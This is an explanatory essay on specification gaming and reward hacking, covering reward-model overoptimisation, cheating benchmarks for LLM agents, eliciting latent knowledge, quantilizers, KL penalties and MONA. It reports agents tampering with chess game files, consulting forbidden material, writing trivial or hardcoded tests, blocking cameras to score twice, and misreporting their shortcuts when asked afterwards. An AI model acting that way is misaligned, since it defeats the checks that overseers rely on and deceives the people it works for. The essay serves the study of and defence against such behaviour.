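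A plan that meets the stated objective but not its purpose differs from model exploitation, where the forecast is wrong and retraining on real outcomes is a sensible fix. The same gap between objective and purpose appears in trained agents. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in four domains by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, in which stronger optimisation could raise the stated reward while performance on the intended objective fell.

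### Loopholes that selection finds by itself

Evolutionary search keeps the best-scoring candidates, varies them at random and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' stories about it. In one, researchers selected simulated creatures for speed, hoping they would walk or crawl, but got tall, rigid bodies that fell over, which counted as moving fast. The creatures were scored in the same simulator they moved in, so the result could not have come from a wrong forecast.

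In another story, GenProg, a system that repairs software by evolving it against a set of tests, had to fix a faulty sorting program. The test checked whether the output list was in order, and GenProg arrived at a program that always returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order. In a different experiment, one candidate program interfered with the reference answers, which led the test harness to give full marks to it and its competitors. People collected these stories because they were surprising, so the stories don't show how often such things happen. They do show that a search can find a flaw in a test without understanding the test or intending to cheat.

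Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) provide the cleanest measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A language model wrote n answers to a request, and a reward model, an evaluator trained to predict which answers people prefer, picked the best. Asking people to grade everything would have been too expensive, so a larger reward model took their place. It supplied the preferences on which the smaller one trained, and it also graded the answers that the smaller one picked. As n grew, the smaller model's scores kept rising, while the larger model's grades rose more slowly and eventually could fall. The grades followed a simple curve:

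true gain = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the policy's ordinary ones, and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. If the true gain peaks at 100 candidates, the formula predicts that it falls to 92% of the peak at 1,000 candidates and 74% at 10,000, and returns to zero only at about five million. The decline is slow because best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was under the policy, which limits how far the selected answers can move from the ordinary ones. Planners that refine their candidates over several rounds have no such limit.

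Because only n changed, the difference in true quality must come from the selection. But the larger reward model has its own flaws, and an answer that exploits a flaw both models share would count as a real gain.

### Language-model agents that cheat at their tasks

In early 2025 Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, told several language models to beat the chess engine Stockfish. According to Fortune (2025), the models played Black and entered their moves through a command line. Many of them cheated, either by getting moves from a chess engine or by overwriting the game's files, and OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 were quick to do so. A game won by tampering still satisfies the instruction to win.

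It is debatable whether this was cheating. One critic of such experiments argued that editing a game file is acceptable in many ordinary circumstances. A researcher defending them replied that nearly all chess games have well-defined rules and that the models have learned them. Phan and colleagues tested how much the prompt's wording matters, using a later chess evaluation from Goodhart Labs in which cheating means consulting an engine during the game. They replaced a statement that the test would measure agents' ability to beat the best chess algorithms with one that referred to "chess ability with other players". GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to zero. Each rate comes from only 20 games, so the zero is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of 14%. No agent can beat a top engine by its own play, so it may reasonably be unclear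 to an agent given that task what its user wants.

CheatBench is designed to remove that doubt. Its ten categories of task include mathematical research, creative writing, protein design, board games and software repair. In most of them the setting, such as a job interview or a tournament, makes clear that the agent should do its own work. The agent can come across a clue that leads to a shortcut, such as another candidate's submission. Finding the clue doesn't count as cheating, but following it to the forbidden material does. One category instead measures how far an agent shifts a probability estimate towards what the user believes or would profit from.

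Averaged over the ten categories, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate of the nine agents, at 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, at 77.9%. An agent's behaviour in one kind of task did not reliably predict its behaviour in another. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2% of board games but in every knowledge-work task. DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated in board games but always did in five other categories. Phan and colleagues also added one of two short reminders to the instructions for four of the agents.

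| Reminder | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 47.4% | 46.0% | 36.7% |
| "Submit your own work" | 79.6% | 4.2% | 16.3% | 22.0% |
| "Don't cheat!" | 58.9% | 2.8% | 13.1% | 17.0% |

An overseer should therefore write down even the expectations that seem obvious, though this barely helped with Gemini. Agents cheated more often in episodes where they voiced a suspicion that someone was testing their honesty (74.6%) than in the others (62.3%).

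The benchmark shows what agents do when honest attempts keep failing and a shortcut is available, so its rates don't describe everyday use. In several tasks, honest work can't succeed at all. The checker for a puzzle about counting jigsaw pieces rejects the true count, and the one for protein designs accepts only sequences that the researchers planted. Even a low rate covers only the temptations that the researchers thought of.

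### Telling the effect of search from the effect of training

The best-of-n experiment isolates the effect of search, because the policy and the evaluator stayed fixed while the number of candidates grew. The evolution stories also show the effect of search, since the whole process consisted of random variation and selection. Search may have contributed to the chess and CheatBench results, but they do not isolate its effect. Reasoning models may compare several courses of action in their long chains of thought, and many CheatBench tasks let agents submit, read the verdict and try again. In one protein-design episode, Claude Opus 5 went looking for a colleague's designs after the checker had rejected seven of its own. It wrote that it shouldn't look at them, then opened the file in its next step. Repeated failure may well have led it to do this, but testing that would require running the same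 agent with fewer attempts.

The researchers varied the model, the instructions and the *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools. Muse Spark 1.3's average rate, excluding the probability-estimate category, rose from 41.6% with its maker's own harness to 96.6% with a general-purpose one. So the rate depends on the whole agent, not just the model. On matched tasks, two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer of the planted clues than newer models did and acted less often on those they found. That could reflect training, general ability or both.

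Phan and colleagues also describe a case that does show the effect of training. Anthropic rolled back a training run after its agents had learned to address reviewers who did not appear in their instructions, and to collect an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers. The reward had made this behaviour a habit, so the agents would not have needed to search for it when they acted.

The essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* separates such "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". An agent with a reflex keeps adding disclaimers after they stop earning reward, while a flexible one changes its behaviour when the rewarded behaviour changes. An overseer can test for the difference by removing the usual shortcut and watching whether the agent still tries it, returns to honest work, or looks for a new one. As with surprising actions, rerunning the same network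 with a smaller search budget helps show whether a cheat comes from the search or is already in the policy.

### When the evaluator is human judgement

People care about broken glasses, but if their opinion of each plan replaces the stopwatch, they can still rate only what the forecast shows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with equipment too complicated for its owner to operate. An AI system operates the equipment as follows.

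1. A world model takes the camera's recent images and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out.
2. People watch predicted videos and judge how good each outcome looks. They can do this even when they can't follow the actions themselves.
3. Engineers train a second model to predict those judgements. This model is the evaluator.
4. The planner searches through many action sequences for one whose predicted video should please people, and the vault carries it out.
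5. Some of the sequences stop the thief. Others let the thief take the diamond but leave a fake on the pedestal, or tamper with the camera so that it goes on showing a diamond.

The outcomes in the last step look alike on video, so the evaluator gives them the same high rating and nothing steers the search towards the sequences that keep the diamond safe. The world model correctly predicted that the camera would show a diamond. Comparing its prediction with the recording afterwards would therefore expose an ordinary world-model error, but not whether the diamond is safe.

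More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues consider independent sensors a good precaution but don't want to rely on them, because a more capable planner may find plans that fool all the sensors together. They also see danger in having to add sensors to guard a diamond from its own security system. Engineers could also refuse to build systems that pick plans nobody understands, or train agents to take only steps whose value overseers can foresee, as the MONA method does. But Christiano and colleagues worry that incomprehensible plans may work very well, in which case somebody will probably use them.

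A milder version of the problem already affects chatbots. Sharma and colleagues, cited by Phan and colleagues, found that training on human preferences can encourage a model to agree with its users rather than tell the truth, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

### Getting a model to report what it knows

To predict what a tampered camera will show, the SmartVault's world model must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose attaching a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads the world model's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. People can train the reporter on simple cases, where a weak AI operates the vault and they can see what happened, and then hope that its answers stay truthful on plans they can't follow.

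But two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. The *direct translator* looks up where the world model places the diamond and puts that into words. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. People are right in the simple cases, so both give identical answers and training does not favor the translator. If the people who label the examples make even a few mistakes, the simulator fits the labels better because it copies the mistakes. When a plan fools people, the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

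Later experiments have had partial success. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a pattern in a model's internal activity that gives a statement and its negation opposite answers. They used no human labels, which avoids copying human mistakes. Across six models, their method was on average 4% more accurate than asking the model directly. But features other than truth can have the same pattern. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed that the method can pick out another prominent feature instead, such as the opinion of a character in the prompt, which is close to what the human simulator would report.

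Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, got better results in a more controlled setting. They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the prompt contained the name Bob. They then trained a *probe*, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity, on prompts without Bob, where the models answered truthfully. On prompts with Bob, the best probe closed 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. When the questions were also harder than those in the probe's training, it closed 75%. This is encouraging evidence that probes trained on easy cases can work on hard ones, but the researchers had built in the errors and knew the right answers, whereas nobody knows them in the SmartVault.

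Asking models about their shortcuts is unreliable. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models took banned shortcuts in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and that when asked afterwards, they said this was wrong less than half the time. AISI looked for shortcuts by having a language model read each agent's full reasoning and actions. This monitor may miss some cases, so AISI treats its figures as lower bounds. The problem is also hard to measure. In a 2026 study of AI agents that do alignment research, Anthropic gives eliciting latent knowledge as an example of a hard-to-supervise task, in contrast to deception and jailbreaks, which have public benchmarks.

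### Whether agents should maximise ratings of their plans

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the design behind the SmartVault is the mistake, however good its evaluator is. In such a system, one part proposes plans and another rates them, and the proposer is built only to find plans that rate highly. A plan that fools the evaluator works as well for this as one that deserves its rating, so the proposer in effect searches for the evaluator's errors, whatever the ratings are meant to measure.

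Turner illustrates this with two children. One wants to carry out plans that his mother would rate as hard work, while the other wants to work hard. At first they behave alike. Then the first child learns that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and overrates any plan that involves being near him, so the child works a little less hard and spends more time by the gym. The second child may misjudge a plan by accident, but he has no reason to look for his mother's blind spots.

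So Turner recommends training agents to pursue the goal itself. He expects thoughtful agents of that kind to avoid fooling themselves, because self-deception would get them fewer diamonds. He is about 95% confident that people will not manage to train an evaluator that is secure against an equally intelligent planner. But he doesn't object to ratings during training, or to an agent that thinks of five plans and takes the one it likes best. A short list of approved plans also avoids this problem, because it leaves the search nothing to exploit.

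Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that a search for highly rated plans will favour the evaluator's errors. But he disputed that the alternative avoids the problem, because teaching the second child to love work also depends on judging behaviour correctly. If overseers reward an agent for making diamonds but several times mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones, the agent may come to value pictures, and it will then pursue them with all its ability. Shah's own example is a child who ends up valuing difficult challenges, enrols in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. He said that considering only two or three plans is not safe in itself either, because one still has to ask where those plans came from.

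A defender of Turner's view answered that designers must give any agent the intended aim, but an agent that maximises ratings also needs an evaluator it can't exploit, whereas one that values the goal directly doesn't. Shah replied that both tasks amount to evaluating an agent's plans accurately, so whoever can do one can probably do the other. The defender granted that the matter wasn't obvious but still thought direct goals more promising, and suggested that the underlying task is to understand an agent's internal reasons for a decision. Shah was happy to count that as evaluating the plan. If overseers can see that the agent made a plan in the normal way to achieve their goals, they needn't predict every consequence.

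Others objected that Turner's argument applies mainly to simple evaluators that never change and face an enormous space of plans. One added that if searching for high-scoring plans is effective, people will do it, so researchers will have to find a way to make it safe.

Experiments with existing planners partly test these arguments. The cross-entropy method is close to the design that Turner criticises because it keeps whichever plans score best. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, longer searches replaced working plans with failing ones on some tasks but did not reduce performance on others, so exploitation is not inevitable at today's search budgets. Turner's firmest claims concern planners clever enough to study their evaluator, which existing planners cannot do. CriticJEPA supports his advice to consider a few sensible plans, since a handful of proposals beat a long search with the same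 world model. It also supports Shah, because the result depended heavily on where the proposals came from.

The evidence supports Turner's alternative less well. KataGo lost to its attacker even without search, so the misjudgement in its trained network appeared without any search for high ratings. The agents that Anthropic rolled back had also picked up a flaw in their reward through training. Neither case involved the kind of reflective agent Turner has in mind, but both support Shah's point that mistakes in training remain when search is removed.

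On this evidence, searching hard against a fixed evaluator adds a risk of its own, which the best-of-n results show directly, but removing the search still leaves overseers with most of the work of judging behaviour. Engineers could measure which design is safer in a given case. They could have one agent search against a flawed evaluator, have another train on the same evaluator and then act without search, and compare the two on a measurement neither has used. If the searching agent's score falls as its search budget grows while the other's stays level, Turner's advice is right for that task.

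### Questions that expose a faulty objective

A supervisor looking at the plan to knock the box onto the belt can ask:

- Which results of this plan does the evaluator ignore? Here they include the state of the glasses, the noise, and anything else on the belt.
- Does any step affect the camera, the checker, the log or the people who do the rating?
- Would the plan still look good on a measurement that the search never used?
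- When engineers improve the world model or raise the search budget, does that other measurement get worse while the score gets better?
- If the person who wrote the objective had heard this plan beforehand, would they have agreed to it?

The separate measurement is usually the most useful, and it can take little effort. If the drop breaks the glasses in one box in ten, opening 30 randomly chosen boxes has a 96% chance of revealing at least one breakage. The inspection works because the search didn't use its results to choose plans. Once engineers add breakage to the evaluator, the robot will look for plans that avoid breakage but sacrifice something else, so overseers will need a new measurement that isn't in the evaluator.

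A spot check also can't expose a problem that the inspector wouldn't recognize. Opening boxes works for glasses because anyone can see that a glass is broken, but in the SmartVault the inspector would have to tell the diamond from the fake.

### Treating the objective as evidence

A planner can also allow for mistakes in its objective before anyone finds them. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed how in *Inverse Reward Design*. People usually write an objective with particular situations in mind, and choose one that produces good behaviour there. The planner should therefore treat the stated objective as a clue to what its designer wanted. Formally,

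probability of the stated objective, given the true one ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in the designer's situations)

where β expresses how reliably the designer picks good objectives. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible true objective.

The warehouse robot's designer wrote the objective "minimise the time to the pallet" for a warehouse that handled only books. Suppose the designer values a delivery at 100 points, minus one for every second it takes. The designer might care only about time, or might also subtract 100 points for a broken box. Because books don't break, the stated objective produces equally good behaviour in both cases, so the designer's choice provides no evidence about which is true.

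When the box of glasses arrives, carrying it is worth 60 points whether or not breakage matters. Knocking it onto the belt is worth 85 points if only time matters and −15 if breakage matters. If the two are equally likely, that averages 35, so the robot carries the box. It would knock the box onto the belt only if the chance that breakage matters were below 25%. A more cautious planner could compare the worst cases, or stop and ask the supervisor.

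Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in small grid worlds. The designer's maps contained grass, dirt and a target, but the agent later encountered lava, and the stated objective gave no guidance on it. An agent that took the objective literally would walk through the lava, while one that accounted for this uncertainty and planned cautiously mostly went around it.

The method assumes the designer noticed what was in the original situations. Suppose the first warehouse had also held glasses and the designer could have written an objective that penalised breakage. With β at 0.05, a designer who cared about breakage would have written the time-only objective 2% of the time, compared with 78% for one who didn't care. The robot would therefore put the chance that breakage matters at only 3%, and it would knock the box down. If the designer had overlooked the glasses, that estimate would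 be much too low.

The robot's list of possible objectives also has to account for breakage, because the robot can't be unsure about a kind of harm that the list omits. And the caution that saves the glasses would also rule out many good plans that nobody anticipated, since such plans usually have some effects about which the stated objective provides no evidence.

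## Keeping the search within what overseers understand

A robot that is uncertain about its objective can only account for harms its designers thought to list. Overseers can instead limit which actions the search may choose, regardless of their scores. Some limits compare each action with the behaviour of people or of a policy that overseers accept. Others require an overseer to judge every step, or restrict how far ahead the search looks. All of them block some good plans as well as bad ones, because overseers apply them without knowing which plans are good.

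### Picking at random from the better actions

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a *quantilizer*, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). It needs a *trusted policy*, whose ordinary behaviour overseers accept. The agent ranks the trusted policy's actions by score and keeps the top actions that together make up a fraction q of that policy's probability. It then picks one at random, in proportion to their probabilities under that policy.

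Suppose the warehouse robot's evaluator scores knocking the box off the shelf highest, gripping it from above second, and gripping the sides last. The trusted policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.01%, just under 10%, and 90%. With q at 1%, the robot chooses from the best-scoring 1% of the trusted policy's probability, which is made up of 0.01% for knocking the box off and 0.99% for gripping from above. The robot therefore grips from above 99 times in 100 and knocks the box off once. If it always took the best-scoring action, it would knock the box off every time.

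The guarantee follows from how the quantilizer sets its probabilities. It divides the trusted probability of each action it keeps by q, so that they add up to one, and gives every other action zero. (The action at the cut-off gets only what is left over.) So for any action a,

quantilizer's probability of a ≤ trusted probability of a / q

Let harm(a) be any measure of harm that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by harm(a) and adding up over all actions gives

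expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ expected harm of the trusted policy / q

If the trusted policy causes an accident in 1 of every 10,000 decisions, a quantilizer with q at 1% causes accidents in at most 1 of every 100. The bound doesn't depend on why an action is harmful, so it holds whether the world model is wrong, the objective is flawed, or both. Carey (2019) notes in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that other researchers independently rediscovered the method for planning with learned world models.

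No rule with the same guarantee can score higher than the quantilizer. A rule that gave some action more than 1/q times its trusted probability would break the bound if that action were the only harmful one. The quantilizer scores highest under this cap because it gives the best-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows.

Engineers can approximate a quantilizer by drawing 10,000 candidates from the trusted policy and picking one of the best 100 at random. On average, one candidate will knock the box off, so the robot will do this in about 1% of decisions. Taking the best of the same 10,000 would raise the figure to 63%. Taking the best of only 100 candidates also limits the risk to 100 times that of the trusted policy and needs a hundredth of the computation, but the choices score a little lower on average. Sampling a quantilizer requires enough candidates to fill the top fraction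 q, which takes a lot of computation when q is tiny. Training a network to behave like a quantilizer is harder, and a commenter on the newsletter of the research group Forethought calls it an open problem.

### Where the quantilizer's guarantee runs out

The cap also limits good but unexpected actions. A policy trained on human games gave move 37 a probability of about one in ten thousand, so a quantilizer with q at 1% would have played it at most one time in a hundred. Allowing the quantilizer to play it every time would require lowering q to 0.01%, which could also allow an equally improbable harmful action every time.

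The bound is also only as reliable as the evidence about the trusted policy. If overseers have reviewed 2,000 decisions without an accident, the trusted policy's accident rate could be about 0.15% and, with q at 1%, the quantilizer's could be 15%. To support the quantilizer's bound of 1 in 100, they would need about 30,000 decisions without an accident.

MIRI also points out that repeated decisions can weaken the guarantee much further. Suppose a storage rack tips over only if the robot puts all of 20 heavy boxes on its left side. The trusted policy picks left or right with equal probability, so it would tip the rack about once in a million times. If the left side is slightly quicker to reach, a quantilizer with q at 50% picks left every time, and the rack falls. Each choice stays within the limit of twice its trusted probability, but 20 doublings multiply the risk by about a million. Engineers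 could apply the rule to whole sequences of 20 placements, which would keep the risk to two in a million, but the robot would gain much less from its search. The original bound does hold for the total harm when each decision's harm is independent of the others and the harms add up.

A quantilizer can also lose benefits that nobody measured. Workers sometimes stop to wipe up a spill, which delays their box but prevents injuries. A quantilizer that ranks their actions by delivery time keeps the hurried ones and drops the careful ones. Carey's analysis supports this concern. If the unstated part of the objective can only lower the score, or raise it by a limited amount, a quantilizer has the best guaranteed performance. If the unstated part can raise the score without limit but lower it only by a limited amount, either imitation or optimisation has a better guarantee. If there is no limit in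 either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. One task rewarded a car between two hills for being far to the right instead of for reaching the finish, and another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward instead of for moving. In the third, a pinball game, the player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as unwanted. The quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring recordings of human play. In each task, an agent trained to maximise the flawed score scored highly but did worse than the quantilizers by the true measure.

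But quantilizing clearly outperformed imitating all the recordings only for the hopping robot, and only with q at 1%. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even though pinball was the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee. The guarantee applies to the exact distribution, but a trained network only approximates that distribution from limited data. The top 1% is about 38 of the 3,835 hopping recordings and about four of the 380 pinball recordings.

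### Penalties for leaving the trusted policy

Developers of language models more often use a softer restraint. They look for the policy π that maximises

average score under π − β × KL(π, trusted policy)

where π supplies the weights in the KL divergence, the version suited to alarms for strange actions, and β is the strength of the penalty. The solution multiplies each action's trusted probability by exp(score / β) and rescales the results to add up to one.

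With this penalty, an action's probability depends on the score the evaluator gives it. Suppose both ways of gripping the box score zero and β is 0.2. The table shows how often the robot knocks the box off for different scores of that action.

| Score for knocking the box off | Quantilizer, q = 1% | Penalty, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 69% |
| 3 | 1% | 99.7% |

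The penalty is stricter than the quantilizer when the evaluator slightly overrates the action, but a large enough error outweighs it. This is a serious weakness because search tends to find large errors. Engineers can instead set a fixed divergence budget, which limits the damage whatever the score. If the trusted policy takes an action with probability 1 in 10,000, a budget of 0.6 nats allows it up to about 10% of the time, 3.9 nats allows it 50% of the time, and 9.2 nats allows it every time. No finite budget allows an action that the trusted policy never takes.

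Overseers still have to choose how strongly to limit divergence. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, object that divergence isn't directly connected to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. They add that the right strength is hard to judge when overseers can't detect the gaming they want to prevent. They object similarly to quantilizers, which require someone to choose both q and the trusted distribution.

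#### When the reference is only an imitation

Overseers often trust human behaviour, but nobody can write down the probabilities of people's actions. Engineers therefore train a network to imitate people and measure divergence from that network instead. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that replacing people with an imitation can remove the protection.

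Suppose the workers never knock a box off the shelf, but an imitation of them does so 1% of the time. The usual training measure is a divergence averaged over the workers' behaviour, and here it is only 0.01 nats, which is an excellent score. If a robot also knocks a box off 1% of the time, its divergence from the imitation is zero, but its divergence from the workers is infinite.

More data can teach the imitator to rule such actions out in familiar situations, but Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal imitator does not fully rule out strange behaviour in new ones. Their imitator assigns a weight to every computer program that might describe the workers, starting with more weight on shorter programs, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. The proof works roughly as follows.

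1. Choose a simple event that has never happened, such as every belt in the warehouse stopping at once.
2. Take any program that describes the workers, and write a twin that behaves identically until the event and pursues the highest score afterwards.
3. The twin needs extra code to recognise the event, calculate the score and search for a plan. If this took 20 bits, the twin's initial weight would be about a millionth of the original's.
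4. The two programs have made the same predictions so far, so no amount of past data changes the ratio between their weights.
5. When the belts stop, the imitator still gives about a millionth of its probability to pursuing the highest score. An agent can switch to that behaviour for a one-time cost of about 14 nats, and then continue at almost no further cost.

The 20-bit figure is only an illustration, and the exact bound includes a term that is hard to estimate. But the bound doesn't depend on how long the agent acts, how much data the imitator had or how safely the workers behaved. More data helps only by using up the simple events, which happens extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

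They also ran an experiment in which a copy of the language model Mixtral played a teacher in a conversation. Training rewarded the copy when a second program judged the student's replies to be positive in tone. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The budget for divergence from the original Mixtral was 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation.

The trained teacher used much of its budget early in the conversation to switch to saying nothing. The student then mostly said nothing too, and the silence earned a steady reward while using little more of the budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also changed from double to single spacing, which left room for more empty replies. With 10 nats, it switched to silence only part of the time. Another language model compared the transcripts and judged the original Mixtral's teaching better than the 10-nat teacher's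 in 85% of cases and better than the 20-nat teacher's in 89%.

A budget of 10 nats is enough to make something that happens once in 22,000 conversations happen every time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence, so the trained teacher was probably further from human behaviour than its budget suggested. Silence was at least as common when the conversation was longer and the total budget stayed the same, so developers should limit total divergence instead of divergence per word.

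The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theorem. The proof relies on reward-seeking being simple, but silence is simple for reasons unrelated to maximising reward. Mixtral is also far from an ideal imitator. Still, the trained agent did find a simple, inhuman behaviour that its imitation of people had not ruled out. Quantilizers have the same weakness. If an imitation gives an action a 1 in 1,000 chance in an unfamiliar situation, a quantilizer with q at 1% may take it 10% of the time, even if no worker ever would.

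#### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps a set of plausible descriptions of the workers and gives each action the lowest probability that any description assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the difference is the probability that the robot asks a person for help.

| | Grip the sides | Grip from above | Knock the box off | Ask for help |
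|---|---|---|---|---|
| First description | 90% | 10% | 0% | |
| Second description | 70% | 28% | 2% | |
| Ordinary imitator (average) | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0% |
| Pessimistic imitator (lowest) | 70% | 10% | 0% | 20% |

If the true description is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the workers do. A divergence budget measured from the imitator is therefore at least as strict as one measured from the workers, and the imitator gives zero probability to anything the workers never do. Engineers can make the set as likely as they wish to keep the true description by enlarging it, but a larger set means more disagreement and more requests for help. Requests become rare over time because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities over all decisions is finite.

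The ideal version is impossible to compute, and in 2024 nobody had a practical approximation to test. A group of separately trained imitators could stand in for the set of descriptions, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility. Imitators trained on the same recordings might all miss the same possibility. The robot also needs somebody to ask and a safe way to wait, which is easy when it is handling a box on a shelf and much harder when it is on a motorway.

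An agent can also have reason to be cautious about its own reward. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), the interviewer Daniel Filan describes an agent that knows rewards can range from zero to a billion but has never received less than 900 million, so it could lose far more than it could gain by trying something strange. Some versions of this agent hand control to a person whenever they expect a low reward.

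### Rating one step at a time

Judging an action is often easier than thinking of it. David Lindner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Filan that he often finds a student's research proposal excellent, though he would not have come up with it himself. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which Lindner developed with Rohin Shah and others, relies on this difference.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, trains the agent to choose the action that maximises

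reward now + expected rewards from all later steps

MONA trains the agent to maximise

reward now + the overseer's approval of the step

To give approval, the overseer estimates how much a step will help with the rest of the task, without seeing what the step leads to. Suppose the robot pushes the box to the edge of the shelf to knock it onto the belt in the next step. Ordinary training would reward the push for the fast delivery that follows. In MONA, the reward for the push depends only on how useful the supervisor thinks it is to have the box on the edge of the shelf. The supervisor doesn't have to foresee the broken glasses, as long as the push looks less useful than a proper grip. Farquhar and colleagues used MONA to train policies, but a planner could follow the same rule by scoring each next step with the overseer's approval instead of a long forecast.

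#### What the experiments found

In one experiment, a language model had to turn a description of a programming problem into test cases, then write a program that passed them. A second language model rated whether the tests were correct, and the program's reward depended on how many of them it passed. After ordinary training, the model wrote tests that were correct but trivial, such as one with an empty list as the input and zero as the answer. It could pass them with a program that always returned zero. The model earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned lower rewards from the same ratings, but its programs did better on the separate tests.

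Filan asked why MONA didn't produce trivial tests too, since a correct trivial test should get as high a rating as a correct thorough one. Lindner thought the rating model probably rated thorough tests higher, though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA removes the reward for preparing an easy second step, but the overseer still has to rate good first steps at least slightly higher than bad ones.

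In another experiment, an agent in a small grid world had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game as soon as it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with a box and then score twice. The researchers based their approval of each step on how much reward a policy that did the task honestly could expect afterwards. Since that policy would never use a blocked camera to score twice, blocking the camera earned no extra approval. MONA also trained the camera-blocking behaviour out of an agent that started with it.

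In a third experiment, on loan applications, ordinary training taught a model to pass on forbidden information in disguise. Training with MONA did not, except when the approval depended on how a second model's decisions turned out.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect approval in the camera task with learned approval. Two small models predicted how likely each step was to lead to the intended behaviour and to cheating, and the difference between their predictions was the approval. The first two rows of the table come from data the original team released, and the third is Heath's best run.

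| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. Heath's agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and it rarely did anything useful. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Most settings also had only one run. It remains unclear whether longer training with learned approval would produce a competent agent or bring back the cheating.

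#### How approval can let the gaming back in

Farquhar and colleagues list several ways to produce the approval. In the safest, overseers judge whether a step would help if they had to finish the task themselves. They could also predict how useful the step will be if the agent continues. This allows more strategies, and the team expects it to be the right version most often. Overseers could hand the prediction to something more powerful, such as a prediction market. At the other extreme, they could let the agent finish the task and rate the result, but this is the same as ordinary training.

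Approval is most dangerous when the overseer can tell that a step will lead to a high score but not that it will do so in a bad way. An overseer who foresees neither gives the step no extra credit, and one who foresees both marks it down. Lindner considers the in-between case unlikely when people simply think a step through, but agrees that a prediction market could produce it. Filan suggests another case, in which an agent sets up a company or a program to pursue a goal, and the overseer expects it to succeed without knowing how.

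A world model could have the same effect. If the supervisor rates each step by watching a forecast of the whole delivery, the push to the edge of the shelf gets credit for the fast arrival in the forecast, and the search is again optimizing for long-term outcomes. MONA can restrain such a planner only if approval depends on whether the supervisor understands how the step helps.

#### What MONA leaves out

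MONA doesn't prevent gaming within a single step. In the programming experiment, a model could still write a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long programs. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such tricks are usually easier to detect than plans spread over several steps, and recommend making steps as large as overseers can still judge accurately. MONA offers little protection if a single step includes an afternoon's work.

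In 2025 they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for existing systems and recommended better monitoring first. Gaming has since become harder to dismiss. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents often write the expected answers directly into their programs or tamper with the tests, sometimes despite instructions not to. Much of this could happen within one step, so the report strengthens the case for better oversight in general more than the case for MONA.

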